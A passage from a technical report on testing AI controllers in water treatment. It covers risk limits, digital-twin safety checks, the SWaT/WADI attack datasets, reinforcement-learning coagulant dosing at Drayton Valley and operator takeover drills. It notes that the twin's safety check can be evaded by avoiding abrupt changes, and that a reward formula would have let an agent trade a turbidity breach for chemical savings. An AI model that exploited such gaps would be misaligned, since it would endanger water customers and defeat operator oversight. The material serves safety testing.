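The risk score rises as the tank moves away from its target level and includes a penalty for heavy pump loads. The utility chooses λ, the limit on extra risk. With λ = 0.2, the system may accumulate at most 20% more risk than the trusted controller would have, and it can use that allowance to save energy or reduce emissions. The algorithm restricts the learned controller to actions that keep risk within this limit.

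Yang and colleagues prove that a fixed weighted average of the two controllers' commands cannot give the same guarantee unless the learned controller's weight is zero. If that controller's advice can be arbitrarily bad, even a small share of it can make the combined command arbitrarily bad.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of demands and prices, which no number of test runs can establish. But it limits only total risk, so the tank can still reach a dangerous level in a single hour. In the 500 m² tank example, with a target of 3.0 m, suppose each hour's risk is the square of the distance from that target, ignoring pump load. A trusted controller that stays 0.5 m low all day accumulates a risk of 24 × 0.25 = 6. With λ = 0.5, the learned system may reach 9. It could hold the tank at exactly 3.0 m for 19 hours and then let it fall by 0.4 m an hour for the last five. Its total would be 8.8,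 which is within the limit, but the tank would end the day at 1.0 m, below the 1.2 m minimum.

The method allows a risk score that penalises low levels more heavily, which would help. But the proof requires the score to be smooth, so it can't include a sudden jump at the 1.2 m minimum, which still needs a separate hard limit.

The proof also assumes that the controller receives an accurate reading of the tank's level. If the sensor sticks at 3.0 m, the algorithm records zero risk from the level while the tank drains, and the inequality still holds for the recorded risk. The limit is also relative to the trusted controller's performance. If the old rule handles a burst main badly, the limit allows the new system to perform somewhat worse.

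### Treatment models and the wastewater benchmark

Treatment is harder to simulate than flow. *Digital Twin Applications in the Water Sector* (Ghorbani Bam, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic models, which are based on physical laws such as the conservation of mass, from empirical models, which learn patterns from data. Hybrid models combine the two. Empirical models are quicker and cheaper to build, but their predictions may violate physical laws.

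A model of chlorine in a tank is a simple mechanistic example. The amount rises with the chlorine flowing in and falls at a rate proportional to the concentration. If 5% decays each hour and no more arrives, 1.0 milligram per litre drops to about 0.3 in a day. Mauery and colleagues use such an equation with a constant decay rate, so a tester would have to raise that rate during the run to reproduce Walkerton, where contamination used up the chlorine.

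The same simulator models settling as a time delay and a filter as a resistance to flow, and it leaves out filter washing. It is adequate for scheduling pumps, but it can't test a coagulant dose because even a wrong dose wouldn't make the simulated water cloudy. Mauery and colleagues built the simulator partly because they found few models suited to controlling drinking-water treatment.

Wastewater researchers have had the Benchmark Simulation Model as a shared test for more than two decades. Its first version describes a plant with five biological tanks and a settling tank, and gives every user the same equations and inflow data. The inflow data come in three two-week files, with a value every 15 minutes. The dry-weather file contains the usual daily and weekly patterns. The rain file adds a long wet spell in the second week, and the storm file adds two short, intense storms, the first of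 which flushes sediment out of the sewers.

The score covers the second week. It includes a pollution index (a weighted sum of the pollutants leaving the plant), the energy used for pumping and aeration, the amount of sludge, and the time spent above the limits for ammonia, total nitrogen and other pollutants. Counting violations separately matters because a controller can lower its average pollution while letting a short peak of ammonia into the river. Standard sensor models add noise and delay to the measurements the controller receives. The second version, BSM2, extends the simulation to the whole plant, including sludge treatment.

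A benchmark of this kind makes it possible to compare controllers. The WaterAdmin and Jordan results can't be compared because the two studies used different networks and scores. But as with any fixed test, developers can tune their controllers to the three published files, so a national test would need some storms that suppliers haven't seen.

### Accurate twins that approve unsafe actions

A digital twin is a model of one plant, kept up to date with that plant's data. An operator or an AI can use it to predict what an action would do before taking it. This only helps if the predictions are accurate for actions rarely or never taken at the plant, and a good record of predicting normal operation doesn't establish that.

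Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, studied the problem in aeration. Wastewater plants blow air into tanks so bacteria can break down ammonia. Less air saves electricity, but too little lets ammonia through and can cause spikes of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas about 265 times as potent as carbon dioxide. The researchers trained a digital twin to predict these effects, then added a check on its approvals.

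The first part of the check measures how far a proposed action is from what the plant has done in similar conditions. The second part looks for contradictions in the twin's predictions by splitting the simulated period where the controls or the inflow change most, running the pieces in sequence, and comparing the result with an uninterrupted run. If one run stays below the safety threshold and another crosses it, the check withdraws the approval and reports the event at which the runs diverged.

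In one example, the unbroken run predicted a nitrous-oxide peak of 0.0426, below the threshold of 0.0465. Splitting the run where the aeration changed raised the predicted peak to 0.0549. BSM2, the reference for the true outcome, gave 0.0599, so the approval based on the unbroken run was wrong.

Simethy and colleagues used BSM2 and data from two Danish plants, Avedøre and Agtrup, as benchmarks. Avedøre serves the equivalent of 350,000 people, and about 43% of its sensor readings were missing. The twin's typical error there was about 1% larger than that of a less transparent reference model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At Agtrup, the twin explained about 75% of the variation in ammonia.

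On BSM2, the researchers tried 27 scenarios with reduced aeration. Seventeen were unsafe, and the twin alone approved 15 of them. The safe scenarios saved a median of 2.4% of aeration energy, while the unsafe ones saved up to 7%. An AI controller that searches the twin for the approved action that uses the least energy will therefore tend to choose actions where the twin's approvals are least reliable.

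A larger set of runs contained 187 false approvals. The check caught 93 of them and wrongly blocked 16 of 653 safe actions. The other 94 unsafe actions got through, so 13% of approved actions were still unsafe, down from 22% before the check. Splitting the runs at random moments caught only 19 false approvals, so the choice of moments matters. When the predictions were 50% longer, the check caught none of 194 false approvals. Simethy and colleagues also note that someone could evade the check by avoiding abrupt changes, much as a series of small set-point increases can fail to trigger an alarm designed to detect a large one.

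They also report that the check removed all unsafe choices in their main BSM2 comparison. That result rests on only three groups of scenarios, so the true rate of unsafe choices could be as high as 71%.

For the two real plants, the researchers replayed past data and gave each method a penalty score in which an unsafe approval counted four times as much as an unnecessary refusal. The check cut the combined score by 43.6%, from 78 to 44. Avedøre, where the score fell from 68 to 39, contributed 29 of the 34 points, although the researchers attribute the gain to Agtrup. Their final method did slightly better than a stricter version of the check, which scored 46, because of Agtrup.

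At Avedøre, a simpler rule that only checked whether an action was familiar approved 17 unsafe cases out of 64. The full check approved three, but its penalty score implies that it also refused 27 safe ones. Operators who see that many needless refusals may start to ignore them, and replaying old data cannot measure this effect.

These results all concern wastewater, and "unsafe" on BSM2 means unsafe according to another model. The percentages don't apply to a drinking-water plant, but the testing method does. A utility that wants to use a twin to check coagulant doses should report how many harmful doses the twin classes as safe, as well as the average error, with separate figures for conditions that are rare in its data. Ghorbani Bam and colleagues cite a drinking-water twin whose turbidity predictions stay within 0.2 NTU. If the target for filtered water is 0.3 NTU, an error that size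 could make a filter that misses the target appear to meet it.

### How many twins are in service

There is little documented evidence of digital twins in working plants. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of 147 studies of digital twins in the water sector, by Ghorbani Bam and colleagues, found only "8–9 full-scale deployments". That range is slightly wrong, as it appears to merge two separate counts in the review.

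Eight of the 147 studies described every component of a complete digital twin, including a way to send commands back to the plant. A table lists nine full-scale systems, but it also draws on projects without formal publications, so the nine are not a subset of the 147 studies and the two counts are not estimates of the same thing.

Seven of the nine digital twins in the table only gave advice. One, at the Lushan Water Supply Company in China, gave advice and also controlled the process. There was too little information to classify the one at the Strongford works in England. Seven of the nine handle wastewater, including one in Porto that also covers drinking water. Ghorbani Bam and colleagues classify most of the nine as "digital shadows", their term for a model that receives data from the plant but can't send commands back.

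The table is incomplete. The literature search covered English-language papers up to May 2025 that used the phrase "digital twin", and the unpublished projects were extra examples. K-water's live use of a twin to check doses in South Korea, for instance, isn't among the nine.

The cases suggest why so few digital twins control anything. At Eindhoven in the Netherlands, predictions of nitrate and suspended solids became less accurate in wet weather, when a plant most needs them. At Lushan, the utility had specified what the twin could change and within what limits. Ghorbani Bam and colleagues conclude that such limits matter more to a twin's practical value than new algorithms do.

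### Rare events and missing faults

Simulation can test an AI in many more storms than it would encounter in live operation. If an AI gets through 10,000 independent simulated storms without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such storms is below about 0.03%. A works that has 20 serious storms a year would need 500 years to collect the same evidence. The calculation applies only to storms like those the simulator generates, so someone has to check that the simulated storms resemble the local weather, including its extremes.

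Simulated tests are also repeatable. Testers can run two controllers through the same storm, with identical sensor noise and the same pump failure at the same minute, so any difference in the outcome comes from the controllers. A language model's answers vary between runs, so testers should repeat each storm many times. A system that fails one run in 100 has an 82% chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

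However, simulators don't fully match the real world, a problem robotics researchers call the reality gap. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, explain that simulators often leave out details such as noise, friction and sensor delays, and that an AI trained without them may perform worse in the real world. The most common remedy is to vary the simulator at random during training. For a waterworks, that could mean changing the pipe roughness, chlorine decay rate and sensor delays from run to run, so that the AI can't depend on one exact set of values.

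Random variation can account for wrong parameter values, but it can't add a part that the model lacks. For example, no choice of pipe roughness would reproduce Milwaukee's returned wash water. Testers can look for such omissions by feeding the simulator the weather and doses from a past incident and checking whether it produces the turbidity that staff measured. They can also train the AI in one simulator and test it in another. WaterAdmin trained and tested its controller in EPANET, so any error in EPANET's physics affected both training and testing. In the wastewater study, BSM2 exposed false approvals because it was a separate model from the twin.

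Some of the missing parts are in the plant's own control equipment. Ghorbani Bam and colleagues note that limits on valves and pumps often sit inside suppliers' proprietary code, which a utility's staff may be unable to read. Their example is a valve that could close fully but whose controller stops it at 10% open. In a simulator without that limit, an AI could learn to stop contaminated water by shutting the valve, and pass every test. At the plant, the same command would leave the valve 10% open. Testers can find such limits by sending the command to the real controller and watching the valve.

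## Experiments on physical test plants

A testbed is a small physical plant or network built for experiments. It lets researchers send commands to real controllers and watch how the valves respond without putting customers at risk. Researchers have used two testbeds in Singapore mainly to test software that detects faults and attacks. At a small plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, researchers let an AI choose chemical doses by trial and error.

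### Singapore's SWaT and WADI

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) opened in March 2015 at iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the testbed treats about 5 gallons (19 litres) of water a minute in six stages. Ultrafiltration pushes the water through a membrane with tiny pores, and reverse osmosis then forces it through a membrane fine enough to hold back dissolved salts.

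The Water Distribution testbed (WADI) can take treated water from SWaT and distribute it to simulated customers. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes its three stages. In the first, two tanks hold the incoming water while a dosing system controls its quality. In the second, the water flows to elevated reservoirs and then to consumer tanks, which fill according to a preset demand pattern. The third stage collects the surplus water and returns it to the start.

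Goh, Adepu and colleagues ran SWaT continuously for 11 days, starting from an empty plant. The plant operated normally for the first seven days, and the researchers staged 41 attacks over the other four, according to iTrust. Some attacks forced pumps or valves into the wrong state, others made subtler changes, and one disrupted filtration for ten hours. The recording covers 51 sensors, pumps and valves. For WADI, iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks over two days, recorded from 123 sensors and actuators.

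Researchers usually train a detector on the normal days, so that it learns how the readings change together, and then run it on the attack days to see whether it raises an alarm. Attacks can have the same physical effects as ordinary accidents. A valve that opens without a command from a controller produces much the same data whether an intruder or a worn part caused it, so a detector that works on the test plant might also have caught the leaking chemical valve at Oxford, Massachusetts.

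### How researchers score a detector

Two numbers describe a detector's performance. Recall is the share of abnormal readings that it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Either one alone can mislead. *SRLR* (2025), which proposes a detector that works out a controller's rules from its data, also tested older detectors on a control system for a power grid. One of them flagged every attacked reading, but only 16% of its alarms were correct. Researchers therefore combine the two numbers into an F1 score:

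F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Many studies, including SRLR, also report a "point-adjusted" F1, which gives a detector credit for a whole attack if it flags any single reading during that attack. The reasoning is that operators need only one alarm to start investigating, but the adjustment can greatly raise the score.

SWaT's test data contain 449,919 readings, one per second, and 12.14% of them (about 54,600) were taken during attacks. One ten-hour attack accounts for 36,000 of these, or about two-thirds. A detector whose only alarm lasted one second during that attack would miss every other attack but still have a point-adjusted recall of 66%, perfect precision and an F1 of 0.79.

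A program that ignored the sensors and raised an alarm in a random 1% of all seconds would do even better. It would have a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm during a five-minute attack. On SWaT its point-adjusted F1 would be about 0.95, while its plain F1 would be 0.02. A point-adjusted score above 0.9 in an older paper is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, unless the paper also reports the plain score.

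A utility would learn more from three simpler figures: how many separate attacks the detector caught, how long it took to catch each one, and how many false alarms it raised per day. The number of attacks in the test data limits what a utility can conclude from these figures. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) counts 35 separate stretches of attack in SWaT and 14 in WADI. If a detector caught all 35 in SWaT, engineers could be 95% confident only that it would miss fewer than about 8% of similar attacks. If it caught all 14 in WADI, they could be equally confident only that it would miss fewer than about 19%.

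### Why most alarms can be false

Abnormal readings are far more common in these recordings than in a working plant, so the same detector's alarms are more likely to be false in the plant. The table shows this effect for a hypothetical detector that flags 90% of abnormal readings and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, applied to 100,000 readings from each of four settings. The rates of abnormal readings for SWaT and WADI come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), and the other two rates are illustrative.

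| Setting | Abnormal readings | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT attack days (12.14% abnormal) | 12,140 | 10,926 | 879 | 93% |
| WADI attack days (5.78% abnormal) | 5,778 | 5,200 | 942 | 85% |
| Plant with about 9 abnormal hours a year (0.1%) | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Plant with about 53 abnormal minutes a year (0.01%) | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

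The detector is equally good in all four rows. In the last row, 99% of its alarms are false because normal readings far outnumber abnormal ones. If it checked the plant once a minute, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day and catch 47 abnormal minutes in a year. Some of the false alarms would come in clusters that an operator could dismiss together, but the operator would still learn that most alarms are false.

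The detector could raise only about one false alarm a week if half the alarms at that plant were to be correct. An attack recording of a few days is too short to confirm a rate that low. Shadow mode suits this measurement much better, because months of ordinary operation are easy to record.

### Weaknesses in the recordings

Studies published in 2026 still use recordings that iTrust released in 2015 and 2017, and the way researchers prepare the data reveals several problems.

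The most serious limitation for water quality is that *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* left SWaT's chemical sensors out of training, because their baselines had shifted between recordings by as much as 18 times their normal variation. This was sensible for a study of flows and tank levels, but it leaves untested whether the detector would catch a chemical overdose. The drift is also a fault that an AI in a working plant would have to handle. The study also removed the first six hours of data, when SWaT was starting up. At Wear Valley, air and loose deposits disturbed the instruments during restarts, so a test for operational AI should include those hours.

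In December 2019, iTrust published a new version of the WADI dataset without the readings from periods when the plant had been unstable. This gives researchers a cleaner definition of normal operation, but real plants are sometimes unstable without being under attack, and those periods are the most likely to set off false alarms.

Mislabelled data can also make test results unreliable. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) trained a compact detector on SWaT and ran it on WADI without retraining, much as a supplier would in a national rollout. The study lists 162,824 attacked readings in WADI, but WADI's two attack days contain 172,800 seconds, of which about 10,000 are abnormal and some 162,800 are normal. iTrust's revised file marks normal readings with 1 and attacks with −1, while *Ti-iLSTM* uses 1 for attacks. The study's count of attacked readings closely matches the number of normal ones, which suggests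 that it swapped the two classes. If so, its WADI results don't measure fault detection.

Checking such details requires access to the data. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of where detectors miss events, could share its reading-by-reading results only with people who hold a licence for SWaT and WADI. A licence doesn't stop suppliers from tuning their products to the 35 known attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) argues that detectors need the plant's network traffic as well as its sensor readings, since some attacks show up in only one of the two.

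All of this tests whether software notices that something is wrong. None of it tests whether an AI would choose a good dose.

### A plant within a plant at Drayton Valley

Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta, draws its water from the North Saskatchewan River. High turbidity in the river often led to boil-water notices, so the town built a new works that can treat 18 million litres a day. The works uses ultrafiltration membranes, which clog if the coagulant dose is wrong. Staff clean them by backwashing, which means pushing treated water through them in reverse.

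In 2020 the University of Alberta, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and the engineering firm ISL began experiments on a miniature plant inside the works. It takes in the same river water and uses the same treatment methods as the full-size plant, but has more sensors. Amii's *ISL Adapt* (2021) reports that all the water it treats goes to the sewer, so the researchers could foul the filters on purpose to see which sensors detected it. Adam White, one of the project's leaders, says in Davidson's *Artificial intelligence provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water in rural community* (2021) that safety and regulation would rule out such experiments on a real plant.

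The AI used reinforcement learning. At each step, a program called the agent reads the sensors and takes an action, such as raising the dose, lowering it or leaving it alone. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent gradually learns to choose actions that increase the total reward, including rewards that arrive well after the action. Its designers don't tell it the correct dose, so what it learns depends on how they define the reward.

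### Learning to dose by trial and error

Liu (2022), in *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes two attempts to control the coagulant. In the first, the agent could dose between 0 and 10 millilitres a minute and lost one point for each millilitre. It also lost points for turbidity in the filtered water, but only above 0.3 NTU:

reward = −dose − 114.3 × (turbidity − 0.3)

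In all five runs, the agent learned to cut the coagulant dose to zero. This was right for the conditions, because the winter river ran clear under the ice and turbidity stayed within the limit without coagulant. But the experiment couldn't show whether the agent would raise the dose again when the spring thaw turned the river brown.

The formula also has a flaw that did not show because the water was clear. Cutting the dose from 10 to 0 gains ten points, and the penalty cancels that gain only once turbidity reaches about 0.39 NTU. In muddier water, the agent could have earned its best score by letting turbidity exceed the limit.

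Liu's revised reward closes this gap. It deducts one point for a full dose and at least five for turbidity of 0.1 NTU or more, so savings on chemicals can't outweigh a breach. It also penalises organic matter in the filtered water, because plant staff had explained that rules strictly control free chlorine, which organic matter uses up. The small plant had no chlorine sensor, so the organic-matter reading served as a rough substitute.

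The first attempt also had a bug that a simulator might never have revealed. The agent was writing its commands to the wrong set-point, the maximum permitted dose instead of the dose itself. The dosing equipment calculated the flow as

dose = 10 × target / maximum

and it delivered the full 10 millilitres a minute whenever the maximum was below the target. With a target of 5, a maximum of 10 gives 5 millilitres a minute and a maximum of 20 gives 2.5. Lowering the maximum to 4, which looks like a safety measure, gives 10. At a working plant, an engineer who tightened the limit in an emergency could have caused an overdose.

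The second attempt used the new reward, the correct set-point and a more powerful learning method. The agent took some 12,000 steps over about ten hours, one every three seconds, and did not improve. Liu blamed a lack of prior training and the delay in the process. After a change in dose, the organic-matter reading took about 30 minutes to start moving and three hours to settle. By the time an action affected the reading, the agent had taken about 600 more. The turbidity and organic-matter sensors also updated only every five minutes, so the agent acted about 100 times on each reading.

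When the controller acted once every three minutes, the delay shrank to ten steps and the reward rose. Liu warns that this was a single short run and that drier weather might have improved the water. To separate the controller's effect from the weather's, Liu proposed copying the operators' settings from the main works onto the small plant as a baseline. The two controllers would still run one after the other, in different weather, unless the plant could treat two streams at once.

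### Predicting the sensors through the seasons

Before giving an agent control again, the team studied whether it could predict the plant's behaviour. *GVFs in the real world* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) used a system that records 480 values every second, or more than 31 million sets of readings a year. The paper describes the system only as a real drinking-water plant, but *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the same work, names the small membrane plant as the source of its own data. The number of channels, the sampling rate and the daily 4:30 a.m. membrane test all match that plant.

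The readings change with the seasons. In winter the water is cold and clear. The spring thaw brings mud and organic matter, and summer rain and mountain snowmelt can cause further surges. The readings also change with the condition of the equipment. Sensor readings shift when staff clean dirty sensors, and membrane pressure depends on how clogged the filters are.

Instead of predicting a reading at one future moment, the program predicted a weighted sum of all the readings to come:

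G = (next reading) + 0.99 × (the one after) + 0.99² × (the one after that) + …

Readings more than a few minutes ahead add little to the sum. If a sensor scaled from 0 to 1 stays at 0.6, the sum is 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. A prediction that starts climbing above 60 is a sign that the reading is about to rise.

With temporal-difference learning, the program can learn from each new reading without waiting for all the later ones. Suppose it predicts 60, the next reading is 0.7, and its new prediction is 61. The earlier prediction should have been about 0.7 + 0.99 × 61 = 61.1, so the program adjusts to predict slightly higher in similar conditions.

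Janjua and colleagues first trained the program on four days of data and tested it on the fifth. Its predictions followed membrane pressure closely, although it misjudged the shape of a pressure rise during a maintenance clean. Across five sensors, it had a lower relative error than a second program that predicted the single reading 100 seconds ahead. The comparison is rough because the first program predicted a weighted sum of future readings, which is smoother than a single reading and so probably easier to predict.

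Over such a short period, a program that stopped learning after training also did well. In a longer test, the researchers trained two versions, one that kept learning and one that did not, on data from 1 to 23 November. They used the following week to choose settings and tested both versions on the first week of December. Both started far from the correct values for water temperature and membrane pressure, and only the version that kept learning closed the gap. The fixed model had become inaccurate within a few weeks, a problem engineers call drift.

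Continued learning complicates testing because a program that adjusts itself every second will differ somewhat from the version that passed. It might also adapt to a slowly failing sensor and treat the false readings as normal. A utility could save a tested version to return to, limit how far the program may move from it, and repeat the stress scenarios on a schedule.

The researchers ran these tests by replaying recorded data in order. This is a fair test of prediction, since the program would have received the same readings live, but it gives no evidence about control because the program never changed a dose.

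### Where the 13% and 15% come from

Later reports of savings at Drayton Valley describe a different stage of the project. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports a 13% cut in chemical use and a 15% cut in water wasted during backwashing, but doesn't say whether these savings came from the small plant or the main works.

In March 2024, *AI makes a splash in water treatment optimization* (Alberta Innovates, 2024) described the AI as still confined to the miniature plant, with hopes of moving it to the main one. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that by June 2025 the AI was adjusting chemicals and filter washing at the town's treatment plant, within ranges that the operators set. The dates suggest that this was the main plant. RL Core, a company co-founded by Martha White, one of the university researchers,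 supplied the AI.

RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* compares the AI's dosing with operators' dosing in 2025 and reports that the 13% saving was at the town's drinking-water plant. The 14.6% backwash figure is harder to trace to a particular site, because RL Core's home page gives it in a garbled sentence that mentions both ultrafiltration and EPCOR, another customer. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* describes membranes nearing or past their ten-year rated life. The small plant only started up in 2020, so those membranes almost certainly belong to the main works.

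| Reported result | Source | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coagulant cut to zero in winter | Liu | Small plant |
| Continued learning corrects seasonal drift | Janjua and colleagues | Recordings from the small plant |
| 13% less coagulant | RL Core | Main works |
| 15% less backwash water | Alberta Municipalities | Probably the main works |
| Membranes let through 25% more water at the same pressure | RL Core | Almost certainly the main works |

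A local news site, Big West Country, reported a 75% reduction in chemical use, citing a toolkit from the same association that gives 13% elsewhere. The two figures can't both describe the same saving, and 13% is more credible because the supplier also uses it, even though it would benefit from reporting the larger number.

The 13% figure comes from a company's comparison at one works, and river conditions could account for part of it. Using less coagulant helps only if the water stays as safe, so another utility should ask for the turbidity, organic-matter and chlorine records from the same months. The published small-plant experiments don't provide that evidence. In those experiments, one agent found the right dose in easy conditions, and another may have improved in harder ones.

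### Whether to simulate first

The Drayton Valley researchers let an agent learn on physical equipment without first training it in a detailed simulator. Janjua and colleagues had no such simulator and no money to commission one. Liu also cites the reality gap between simulators and real plants, and notes that many simulators pause while the agent decides, but water in a real plant keeps flowing. Liu considers treatment plants a safe place for an agent to learn because built-in protections block dangerous actions.

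Other researchers train controllers in simulation first because trial and error on a real plant can do damage. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) argues that an agent cannot make thousands of attempts on costly pumps that have to run continuously. That study used the station's historical records to build a model of it, let the agent try every possible action in the model, and only then moved the agent to the station. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) likewise trained a controller in simulation before testing it on real laboratory water tanks. To prepare the controller for differences between the simulation and the tanks, the researchers trained it on many versions of the model and gave it the accumulated error as an input so that it could correct small, persistent errors.

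The disagreement arises partly because pumps and tank levels are much easier to simulate than coagulation. A team that insisted on an accurate dosing simulator might never start.

An agent that learns only on the physical equipment learns slowly. At one decision every three minutes, it takes 25 days to make 12,000 decisions, and it can train on only one spring thaw a year.

In the Drayton Valley project, Coblin and colleagues also used past recordings as a stand-in for the plant. Their model finds the three most similar moments in the data, copies what happened after one of them, and repeats the process from there. For membrane pressure, it produced realistic sequences of 30,000 steps, while neural networks that predicted one step at a time usually broke down after 50 to 100. The researchers used the model to choose how fast a prediction program should learn, and it generally ranked the options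 correctly. It was less good at imitating a particular later season, even when they started it from moments that resembled that season.

A model like this can only reproduce what the plant has already done. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends using existing plant data to assess controllers before deployment, which would cost little and catch some bad controllers. But competent operators rarely choose terrible doses, so their records contain few examples of the effects. Researchers can fill that gap at a test plant by deliberately dosing too high or too low and clogging the filters.

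Liu's approach seems reasonable for a plant whose water goes to the sewer, where the worst likely outcome is a ruined membrane. It would be much harder to defend at a works that supplies a town. Liu's argument about built-in protections is weak there, because the Oxford plant's alarm and shutdown both depended on one broken probe, and the small plant's dose limit could trigger a full dose. By October 2023, a second team at Amii had built a simulator from the main works' data and was training agents in it. Alberta Municipalities still says the finished approach "avoids costly simulations".

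Test plants and simulators work best together. Engineers can use Liu's measurements to check a simulator, in which a change in dose should start to affect organic matter after about 30 minutes and take full effect after about three hours. If the simulated water responds at once, they know the model is wrong before they rely on it to simulate a storm.

### What changes at full size

Some findings from a test plant should carry over to a larger one. Dirty sensors, mislabelled set-points, slow chemical reactions and clogged membranes cause trouble at any size. An AI that can't cope with them on a small plant should not be used on a large one, but success on a small plant is harder to interpret.

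SWaT would treat about 27,000 litres in a full day, while Drayton Valley's main works can treat more than 600 times as much. Larger tanks and longer pipes change how well chemicals mix and how long a mistake takes to appear. Drayton Valley's small plant typically produces water for only about 20 minutes before it backwashes, and it switches between operating modes more often than the main works does. An agent that learned its timing on the small plant would have to relearn it for the main works.

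The small plant takes water from the same river as the main works, so it is a good test for Drayton Valley but a poor one for a town that draws on a lake or a well. The type of filter also matters, because membranes hold back particles by pore size and may keep out germs at a coagulant dose too low for a sand filter to do so. A country with many kinds of waterworks would need several test plants, or one that engineers can move and refit.

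Ageing is the hardest condition to reproduce. SWaT's main recording lasted 11 days, and Coblin and colleagues had just over two years of data. Too much coagulant can take days to clog a membrane visibly and months to weaken it permanently, and a filter may stay in service for more than ten years. Engineers can install worn membranes and old pumps in a test plant to see how an AI handles them, but they have to keep measuring for years after the AI goes into service to find out whether its own decisions wear equipment out faster.

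## How operators watch the AI and take over

The small plant in Drayton Valley sent all its water to the sewer, so nobody had to catch the AI's mistakes in time. In a working plant, that is usually the operators' job. They have to see that a dose is wrong, take over, and run the plant by hand before badly treated water reaches customers. Tests therefore have to cover the operators and their screens as well as the software.

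### What the screen and the log should show

The operator first needs to see the AI's inputs, with the age of each reading and a warning if an instrument has failed. The screen should show the raw reading beside the value the model receives, because the two can differ. Lecture slides on K-water's plant at Hwaseong, *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, describe a filter that smooths the data and removes extreme values. This filter keeps a false spike out of the dose calculation, but it could also hide the start of a real one.

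The operator should also know which measurements the model leaves out. The Hwaseong team considered 26 inputs for its coagulant model and kept four, all measured in the incoming water: turbidity, pH, conductivity and temperature. It dropped algae counts, alkalinity and the turbidity of the settled water, among others. The four inputs it kept don't show whether the last dose worked, so somebody has to watch the result.

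The screen should show the AI's dose next to the dose that conventional control would have given. A gap between them shows the operator where to look, but it doesn't prove that the AI is wrong, since an AI that always matched the old formula would be of little use. The conventional calculation should use a different sensor if possible, because both methods can produce the same wrong dose if they rely on the same stuck meter.

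The distance to each hard limit is most useful when shown as the time left before reaching it. If the dose is 40 milligrams per litre and rising by 2 a minute, and the limit is 60, the operator has ten minutes before the dose reaches the limit.

Finally, the log has to separate the AI's commands from human ones, so the AI needs its own account. Each entry should give the time, the old and new values, the source of the command, and whether the equipment carried it out. In advisory mode, it should also record whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that process plants store records of manual interventions but rarely analyse them. At one gas company, the way staff had recorded the data made it hard to measure operator behaviour usefully, so it is worth checking the log before the first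 drill.

### A storm drill, minute by minute

Suppose a utility runs a drill on a simulator connected to copies of its control screens. The AI has closed-loop control of the coagulant, and water takes 40 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the filter outlet. In this simplified example, the right dose in milligrams per litre is 17.5 plus half the river's turbidity in NTU. The AI and the conventional calculation each use a different turbidity meter.

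| Minute | River turbidity | AI's meter | Dose given | Dose needed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | Normal operation |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | Storm arrives; turbidity starts rising by 2 NTU a minute |
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 30 | Testers freeze the AI's meter |
| 30 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 40 | Gap between the AI's dose and the conventional one reaches 10; alarm sounds |
| 33 | 51 | 25 | 30 | 43 | Operator sees the flat line and says the meter is stuck |
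| 36 | 57 | 25 | 46 | 46 | Operator switches dosing to manual and enters 46 |
| 42 | 65 | 25 | 50 | 50 | River has peaked; operator checks a hand sample and enters 50 |
| 60 | 65 | 25 | 50 | 50 | Operator sends filtered water to waste |
| 65 | 65 | 25 | 50 | 50 | Filtered water passes 0.3 NTU |
| 76 | 65 | 25 | 50 | 50 | Filtered water falls below 0.3 NTU |
| 90 | 65 | 25 | 50 | 50 | Operator resumes supply; the AI stays off |

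The operator regains control of the dosing pump at minute 36, but the water already in the tanks is still short of coagulant. In this simulation, a shortfall of more than 5 milligrams per litre raises the turbidity of the filtered water above 0.3 NTU. Water dosed between minutes 25 and 36 exceeds that shortfall and reaches the filter outlet between minutes 65 and 76. An operator who corrected the dose but did nothing else would send out 11 minutes of poorly filtered water, or about 180 cubic metres at a plant that treats 1,000 an hour.

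Sending the water to waste prevents this, but customers then depend on stored water for half an hour. The simulator should therefore include the storage tank, and some runs should start with it half empty. The AI should stay off until a technician has repaired the meter and the AI's recommendations have matched sensible manual doses for a while.

### Scoring the drill

| Measure | Definition | Result above |
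|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the fault until the operator identifies it | 13 minutes |
| Time to act | From then until the first correct command | 3 minutes |
| Wrong interventions | Human commands that make matters worse, including takeovers when the AI was right | None |
| Missed interventions | Necessary actions that the operator took too late or not at all | None |
| Time outside limits | Minutes beyond a limit, both inside the plant and in the water supplied | 11 at the filters, 0 in supply |

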